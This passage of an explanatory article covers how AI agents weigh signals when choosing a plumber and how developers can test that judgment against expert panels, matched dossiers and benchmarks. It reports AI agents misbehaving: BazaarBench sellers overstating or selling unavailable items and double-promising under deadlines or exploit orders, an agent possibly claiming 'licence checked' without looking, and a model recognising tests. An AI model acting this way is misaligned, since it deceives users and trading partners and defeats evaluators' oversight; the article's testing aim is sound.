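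Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that among sound plumbers, and separately among unsound ones, one signal doesn't help to predict another. This is rarely exactly true. B's long run of reviews and its licence record both partly reflect the fact that B has stayed in business, so the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice. If B's licence contributes a ratio of only 1.4 once the reviews are counted, B's chance of sound work drops to 90% and its expected cost rises to $1,819, just $3 below C's. Double counting can also make a plumber look worse. If A forgot the permit and the parts because A is new to the job, the short history and the incomplete quote are partly the same evidence.

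### What a credulous agent would conclude

Suppose another agent takes each signal at face value. It treats a fast reply as a sign of good organisation, counts all of A's reviews, accepts the printed licence number and sees the $900 price as an advantage.

| | Plumber A | Plumber B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Reviews | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Licence | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Price | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance of sound work | 95% | 88% |

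This agent ranks A first and estimates that A will cost about $960 including repairs, roughly half the careful agent's figure.

The credulous agent's four ratios for A are each between 1.5 and 2.2 times the careful agent's, and any of them might seem reasonable alone. Together, these differences make A's odds about 12 times higher. If the agent corrected any one of the four ratios, A would still be ahead of B. A developer who fixes only an agent's trust in fake reviews may therefore find that it still books the same plumber.

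The credulous agent would also be more confident than the careful one, so asking it how sure it is wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How newcomers fare

C's six reviews get a ratio of 1.1, so the agent has learned little from them, good or bad. A licensed newcomer with no reviews and an ordinary price would have odds of 2 × 2.0 = 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of doing sound work. On this job, the newcomer's expected repairs would cost about $154 more than B's, so the newcomer could win the work by charging less than $1,546. C needs to take only $37 off its price to overtake B.

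If every agent followed a rule such as "only consider plumbers with at least 20 reviews", newcomers could never get the jobs that would earn them reviews. Customers would lose too, because established firms would face less competition.

Newcomers did surprisingly well in the freight simulation. The favourites were often full or expensive, so agents tried carriers with few or no ratings. One carrier with a true reliability of 90% started with a displayed rating of 0.25 out of 1, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads in the month and ended with a rating of 0.84. But reviews in that market were honest and an unreliable carrier did its customers no harm, so the agents risked nothing by experimenting, whereas plumbing customers do take a risk. Nobody needs to try C when business is slow, either, because B has free appointments.

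Giving newcomers a bonus would reward firms that reopen under a new name to escape a bad record, so a ratio of 1.0 for missing reviews is safer. If many new firms in a town turn out to be renamed old ones, newcomers there should start from odds lower than 2 to 1.

Small jobs are a better way for a newcomer to build a record. If a botched tap washer replacement would cost $100 to fix, choosing the newcomer over B adds only about $13 to the expected cost, which the newcomer can offset by charging slightly less. A company that runs many agents could suggest licensed newcomers for such jobs, as long as it tells the user that the plumber is new and lets them decline.

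## Testing an agent's vetting against careful human judgment

A developer can't tell a gullible agent from a careful one by reading their recommendations, since both will give a name, a price and some plausible reasons. The developer has to compare the agent's choices with a standard, and what counts as a mistake depends on the standard.

### Customers, experts and outcomes as yardsticks

The easiest standard to collect is what customers usually do, because booking platforms hold records of millions of hires. But customers rarely look up a licence, so an agent that copied them perfectly would rarely look one up either.

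The outcome of the job is closer to what the user cares about, but it also depends on luck. On the estimates used so far, Plumber A has a 61% chance of doing sound work and Plumber B has a 93% chance. An agent that books A without checking anything will look right about three times in five, and one that carefully chooses B will sometimes look wrong. A flue that draws badly may also go unnoticed for years.

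An experienced plumber or building inspector can judge today whether booking A was reasonable on the evidence available. They think about flues and permits, which customers overlook. But they disagree with each other, and they can all be wrong in the same way.

Suppose the agent books a tradesperson without looking up their licence, and the new heater works. Most customers would have done the same, but an expert would still call the booking a mistake. The expert's verdict is more useful to a developer than the outcome or what most customers would do, because the agent will use the same method on the next thousand jobs. The main standard should therefore be careful human judgment, meaning the choice an informed person would make with time to check records and compare quotes. Developers still need outcomes to check whether the experts are right.

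### What official advice asks a careful person to do

Government agencies have written down much of this standard. The FTC tells homeowners to confirm a contractor's licence with the state or county, ask for proof of insurance, search for complaints and get several written estimates. It also advises them not to take the lowest bid automatically, and to ask for an explanation if the estimates differ a lot.

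CSLB's *How do I find the right licensed contractor?* says more bluntly that a bid far below the others probably means the contractor made a mistake or left out work that competitors included, as A did with its $900 quote. CSLB also warns that a printed licence number may not be valid, and tells homeowners to compare the contractor's pocket licence with a picture ID. An agent can't see who comes to the door, but it can remind the user to make this comparison.

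Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries (L&I) adds several warning signs in *Hire Smart Step-by-Step*, including a credential or reference that the customer can't verify, a special price for signing today, and a request that the customer get the building permit. None of these agencies suggests favoring a contractor for replying quickly.

A tester shouldn't copy the advice word for word. L&I also treats exceptionally long warranties as a warning sign, which makes sense if the firm may soon disappear but not if an insurer backs the warranty. It also lists wanting to do most of the work at weekends or after hours, which would count against an emergency plumber. A check can mean different things in different trades. According to an L&I leaflet, contractors in Washington don't have to pass a skills test to register, although the state tests and licenses electricians and plumbers. The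 advice also comes without evidence that customers who follow it get better work.

A panel can use the advice to choose a tradesperson in each case. It might include a building inspector, a consumer adviser, a former licensing board investigator and two plumbers from another region, who have no stake in the local market. Each member gets the same dossier and access to records as the agent, and perhaps an hour per case. Members should first choose alone and write down which facts decided their choice. The tester will need these individual answers later, even if the panel changes its mind after discussing the case.

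### The right signals, used consistently

An agent can disagree with the panel because it trusts the wrong signals or because it uses the right ones inconsistently. The lens model, developed from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two problems.

The tester fits two regressions to the same set of dossiers. One predicts the truth, such as how sound each plumber's work was, from the signals in the dossier. The other predicts the agent's ratings from the same signals. The lens model equation then breaks down the agent's accuracy:

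$$r_a = R_s R_e G + C\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the agent's ratings and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well the signals predict the truth. No agent can do much about a low value, because the dossier doesn't contain enough information.
- $R_s$ is how closely the agent's ratings follow one fixed weighting of the signals, a measure of its consistency.
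- $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the agent weighs the signals roughly as it should.
- $C$ captures anything the agent gets right that neither regression explains, such as a telling combination of signals.

In earlier research the average value of $C$ was only 0.08, so Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left it out of their analysis. Without it, accuracy is just $G \times R_e \times R_s$. Here are two made-up agents:

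| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the right weights ($G$) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Consistency ($R_s$) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Predictability of the truth ($R_e$) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Achievement ($r_a$) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Achievement if perfectly consistent | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Both agents are equally accurate, but they need different repairs. X weighs the signals well on average, but its ratings vary too much, so the developer could average several runs or replace the ratings with a formula fitted to them. Y consistently overvalues some signal, perhaps reply speed, so making it more consistent would barely help. Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own ratings. Earlier reviews found that bootstrapping improved slightly on human judges, and Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger gain after correcting for measurement error and similar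 problems.

Real models can also reach similar accuracy with different weightings. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, gave five models 600 past credit applications, half of them good risks. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, with 52.5% accuracy, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good, with 48.3% accuracy.

An agent's use of signals can also change when its developer updates the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the lens model to small language models that had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. It compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The match between the model's weighting of the signals and the right weighting fell from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B, but rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3 8B. After post-training, all the models in this analysis treated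 long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored how often a review used words like "I" and "my", the most informative single signal. A developer should therefore repeat the test after every update.

The regressions can mislead if an agent follows a strict rule instead of adding up weights. An agent that always rejects plumbers without an active licence may still appear inconsistent when its decisions are fitted to a linear formula. Repeating some cases checks consistency more directly. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) did this in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, including five repeats among 25 patient cases.

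### How much agreement is more than luck

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a plumber is acceptable, the tester can simply count how often the agent and the panel agree. But two judges who both accept most plumbers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the panel and the agent each judge 100 plumbers:

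| | Agent accepts | Agent rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Panel rejects | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The agent's decisions match the human ones on 75 of the 100 plumbers. If the agent had accepted 65 plumbers at random, both would have accepted 39% (0.60 × 0.65) and both would have rejected 14% (0.40 × 0.35), so chance agreement is 53%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.47, which means the agent achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

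Kappa reveals an agent that accepts everyone. If the panel accepts 90 plumbers in 100, that agent agrees with the panel 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The test should therefore include many plumbers the panel would reject, even if they are rare in the market.

Whether 0.47 is good depends on how well the panel members agree with each other. Suppose half the plumbers are sound and each member judges 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. Two members then agree on 82% of cases, a kappa of 0.64. Even an agent that was always right would agree with any one member only 90% of the time, a kappa of 0.80. It would agree with the majority of five members 99% of the time, but only because their errors are independent. If all five believe the same unreliable directory, a majority vote won't correct the directory's errors.

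The tester should therefore compare the agent with each member and the members with each other. If the members' average kappa with each other is 0.5, an agent that averages 0.47 with them does about as well as one more member would. If the members average 0.9, an agent at 0.47 is doing badly. Cases on which the panel splits three to two need separate treatment, since neither answer is clearly wrong. For these, the tester could check whether the agent told the user that the choice was close.

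### Dossiers that differ in one signal

Agreement scores show how often an agent goes wrong but not which signal misled it. To find out, the tester can write pairs of dossiers that differ in only one signal and see whether the agent's choice changes.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used this method on 13 models in *What Counts as Evidence?* In one test, two sources disagree about a fact, and one of them has been right more often in the past. The researchers swapped the two sources' histories, kept everything else the same, and measured how much more often the model chose a source's answer when that source had the better record. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had the better record.

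| Model | Recognised the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

So it is better to test how an agent responds to a suspended licence than to ask it whether one matters. A small change wasn't necessarily a mistake here, because the scenarios had no single right answer. GPT-5.4 did respond strongly to whether reports were independent. When a trusted check settled the disputed fact, all five of these models were right at least 96.8% of the time, which is encouraging for agents that look things up.

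For plumbers, official advice and common sense supply many of the right answers:

| What differs between the two dossiers | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The licence is active or suspended | Stop choosing the plumber with the suspended licence |
| The reply took two minutes or five hours, and the heater drips into a bucket | Choose the same plumber |
| The reply took two minutes or five hours, and the tank has burst | Possibly choose the faster plumber |
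| The licence number belongs to this firm or to another one | Ask for an explanation before booking |
| The quote has a sales sentence or doesn't | Choose the same plumber |

A contractor's licence can be suspended for reasons other than bad work. CSLB's *Major Reasons for Suspension and How to Reinstate Your License* lists a cancelled bond, an expired workers' compensation policy and an unresolved court judgment among the causes. Whatever the cause, a contractor may not take on work with a suspended licence, so the agent should change its choice. If it rejects a suspended plumber and tells the user "this plumber does poor work", it has made the right choice but given an unsupported reason.

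Suppose the agent books a plumber in 40 of 50 dossiers when the licence is active and in 6 of 50 when it is suspended. The booking rate has fallen by 68 percentage points, which is a change in the right direction. The tester should still report the six bookings separately, because each would have sent an unlicensed plumber to someone's home.

It takes more cases to show that a signal has no effect, because models sometimes choose differently even when nothing has changed. If that happens in 8% of pairs, testing 50 pairs measures the effect of reply speed to within about 8 percentage points either way, and testing 400 pairs measures it to within about 3.

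If an agent fails one of these tests, an explicit rule may help. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models an organised record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle increased the effect of the sources' histories by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models, but brought no comparable improvement in the smallest.

### False credentials and cases with nobody to book

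Some dossiers should contain lies that a lookup would expose. The tester can build a mock licence register and mock insurers, then give one plumber a different firm's licence number and a second plumber an expired insurance certificate. The agent passes if it finds the problem before booking. It shouldn't get credit for a general warning that "credentials may be inaccurate".

Other dossiers should include true claims that look suspicious, such as a licence under the owner's name instead of the trading name. Without them, an agent that distrusted everyone would get a perfect score. The tester should also include a harmless claim that nobody can verify, to see whether the agent labels it as unverified and carries on.

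A fair test must also let the agent do something other than book. In one dossier, all three plumbers could have suspended licences, so the right answer is to decline and widen the search. In another, the user writes "my heater is leaking" without saying how badly, and the agent should ask before deciding how much speed matters. The tester can take the mock register offline to see whether the agent reports that it couldn't check. Since an agent could pass all these cases by asking the user about everything, the tester should also count unnecessary questions in the easy cases.

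### Scoring checks, harm and confidence

An agent can reach the right choice by luck, so the tester should also score the checks it made. CSLB's card of ten tips, *Make Sure Your Contractor Measures Up*, is short enough to turn into a scoring sheet:

| Tip | Evidence that the agent followed it |
|---|---|
| Check the licence number with the board | A request for that number in the register's own log, before the booking |
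| Get at least three bids | Three written quotes for the same work |
| Confirm workers' compensation insurance | A lookup of the entry in the licence record |
| Pay no more than 10% or $1,000 in advance, whichever is less | The amount of the first payment |
| Put all expectations in writing | A reader's judgment of whether the contract covers what the plumber promised |

Software can score the first four rows, but the last needs a person or a model acting as a judge. The tester should decide which rows need judgment, because models are unreliable at this. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models which rules a fixed procedure could check. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases (kappas of 0.92 to 0.99) but much less on regulatory text (0.20 to 0.50). On the rules of a working AI agent, all four tended to say a fixed check was enough when the rule needed judgment.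 Rhodes also recommends using only records the agent can't write. For plumbers, that means checking the register's log, since an agent could write "licence checked" without looking.

An agent might look up every licence and then ignore the results, so the tester should report checks and choices together.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose that accepting a plumber whom the panel rejects costs the user $1,200 on average, while rejecting one whom the panel accepts costs $100 in delay or a higher price. The agent in the kappa example wrongly accepts 15 plumbers and wrongly rejects 10, which costs $19,000, or $190 per case. A more cautious agent might wrongly accept 3 and wrongly reject 22. It would also agree with the panel on 75 cases, and its kappa would be only slightly higher, at 0.52, but its errors would cost $58 per case. The test should assign some cost to rejecting good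 plumbers, or it will favour agents that reject every newcomer.

The agent's stated confidence matters too. An agent is well calibrated if about 90% of the plumbers it rates as 90% likely to be sound are sound. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means sound and 0 means unsound, so a lower score is better. Suppose 61 of 100 plumbers with records like A's are sound. The credulous agent, which gives each of them 95%, scores 0.61 × 0.05² + 0.39 × 0.95², or about 0.35. An agent that gives each of them 61% scores about 0.24.

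The tester can also vary what the agent knows about the local market. If the tester writes in one dossier that half the town's plumbers are sound and in another that nine in ten are, the agent's odds that a plumber is sound should be nine times as high in the second. Laubrock ran a similar test with texts written by people or AI. Before post-training, the models adjusted too little to the stated share of AI texts. Afterwards, five of the six adjusted too much, and one adjusted by almost four times the correct amount on a logarithmic scale.

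### How BazaarBench audits delegated trades

No public benchmark seems to test an agent on hiring a tradesperson from the first search to the final payment. Microsoft's simulated contractor market leaves out the quality of the work, and the study of AI referrals to doctors and nursing homes did not look at what happened after the recommendation. The most useful model for such a benchmark comes from second-hand goods.

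In *BazaarBench* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues simulated a marketplace in which 100 AI agents buy and sell items for their users. They ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, saved them, and made copies. In each copy, one of five tested models took over the same 20 agents for another seven days, with ordinary instructions, added deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. This made 45 runs. Runs in the same market start from the same saved state, so they work like matched dossiers on a larger scale.

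The simulator logs every action and separately records each item's owner and original condition. Wang and colleagues looked for six failures: overstating an item's condition, selling an item the agent doesn't have, promising one item to several buyers, confirming a deal too early, mishandling personal information or moving payment off the platform, and making false claims about reputation. The ownership and condition records settle most questions about the first three. OpenAI's GPT-5 judges most of the others by applying written criteria to the messages. The benchmark also tracks how far each failure got, from an idea in the agent's recorded reasoning to a completed deal.

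The completion rate was a poor measure of safe behaviour. Under ordinary instructions, the platform recorded 86% of agreed deals as completed. When Wang and colleagues assumed that buyers would discover a missing or overstated item on inspection and refuse it, the share fell to 70%.

Deadlines made some failures more common. Attempts to promise the same item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break a rule. A tester could add "get this done today" to a plumbing dossier and see whether the agent skips the licence lookup. When tested sellers were ordered to exploit others, the share of deals in which they supplied unavailable or overstated items rose from 15% to 33%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13% to 16%.

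Buyers could inspect items in person, but the inspection tool returned a value stored with the seller's listing. In 1,407 of the 1,422 deals that the researchers' audit rejected, the value the buyer saw was consistent with the listing. A mock licence register that repeated the claims on a plumber's website would have the same flaw, so the tester needs to keep the true records separate.

A version of BazaarBench for home repair could record when the agent looked up the licence, what the plumber promised, when each payment left the user's account and when the permit inspection happened. Paying the final bill before the inspection would count as confirming a deal too early. BazaarBench can't measure the quality of the work, because its goods are simulated and nothing is physically delivered.

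### Panels can share human biases

An agent can score well by copying a panel's prejudices. In Weller and Barkett's credit data, for example, past decisions put about as much weight on applicants' sex and marital status as on their property or housing, and also gave weight to whether they were foreign workers. The models relied less on sex, marital status and foreign-worker status than the past decisions did, and closer agreement on these would have made the models worse.

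A panel of established plumbers might favour long-established firms, or distrust messages in imperfect English. The tester can hide names and photos, or give half the panel the same dossier under a different name to see whether the name affects their choices. If it does, those verdicts shouldn't count as correct answers.

Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings did not correlate with how long the patients lived. In another, executives and sales staff predicted a magazine's advertising sales, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with actual sales. Nobody knows where a panel judging plumbers would fall in this range, which is the main reason to compare its verdicts with outcomes.

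### A model judge may share the agent's blind spots

Model judges are popular because they are cheap. Wang and colleagues put the token cost of judging their 48 reported runs, including the three original markets, at about $6,500. In a sample of 200 cases, the judge agreed with human labels on 188 (94%), but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy if most of the cases were easy. The judge's input also showed which model it was judging and under which instructions, which may have influenced its judgments.

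If the judge and the agent make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Rhodes tested whether agreement with a reference judge could confirm that a fixed check was enough for a rule. Agreement ranged from 30% to 77% across groups of rules, but the groups with higher agreement didn't have a larger share of rules that a fixed check could settle. Asking several models has the same weakness. When all four models in that study called a rule checkable, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on the AI agent's own rules, where they tended to make the same mistakes.

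The tester should therefore settle as much as possible from records and use a model judge only for the rest. The tester should also hide the agent's name from the judge and have people review a random sample of all its verdicts, including those that reported no problem, because a sample of only the reported failures would leave out any the judge missed.

### Dossiers may not resemble a live market

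A dossier presents the facts neatly, but a real agent has to collect them from phone calls, late replies and badly designed websites. Yang and colleagues tested a similar difference by asking 97 experienced and student nurses to judge which of 25 patients were at risk. The nurses judged the patients on paper, then judged the same patients about a week later using a computerised mannequin that breathed and groaned beside a monitor. With the mannequin, they were about as consistent but less accurate, and their weighting of the vital signs was further from the best one. The order may have affected the results, since the mannequin always came second, but practice would normally have improved the later judgments.

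An agent's score on dossiers could likewise be too high. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Laubrock cites research showing that one model internally represented being evaluated even before post-training, and that supervised fine-tuning strengthened this representation.

The developer can narrow this gap by running the agent on real requests without letting it book. The agent searches, looks up records and makes its choice, while a person handles the hiring. The panel then reviews a sample of these cases using everything the agent could have found. This tests the agent's searching and reading well but its negotiation less well, since plumbers shouldn't have to prepare quotes for jobs the agent can't give them.

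### Hidden work takes years to judge

Suppose one agent's plumbers do unsound work on 7% of jobs and another's on 39%, the estimates for B and A. If every fault were discovered, about 25 jobs per agent would usually be enough to show the difference. If only a fifth of the faults are discovered within a year, the visible rates are 1.4% and 7.8%, and the tester needs about 160 jobs per agent. The developer may have replaced the model by the time those jobs are finished.

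Permit inspections give faster results. L&I advises homeowners to have work inspected before the contractor covers it up, because uncovering pipes or wiring later costs time and money. The developer could also pay an independent plumber to examine a random sample of finished jobs within a few weeks. If the panel approved a booking and the inspector then finds a dangerous flue, the tester should recheck the dossier for a warning that the panel missed. One such case may be bad luck, but several with the same warning are a reason to change the panel's standard.

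Neither inspection shows whether the old heater needed replacing. To find out, the tester can use a method from the undercover repair studies and have an engineer prepare a heater with a known fault, such as a leaking valve, before the agent looks for a plumber. If the agent's plumber recommends a new tank, the tester knows the diagnosis is wrong and can see whether the agent asks for a second opinion or pays the deposit.
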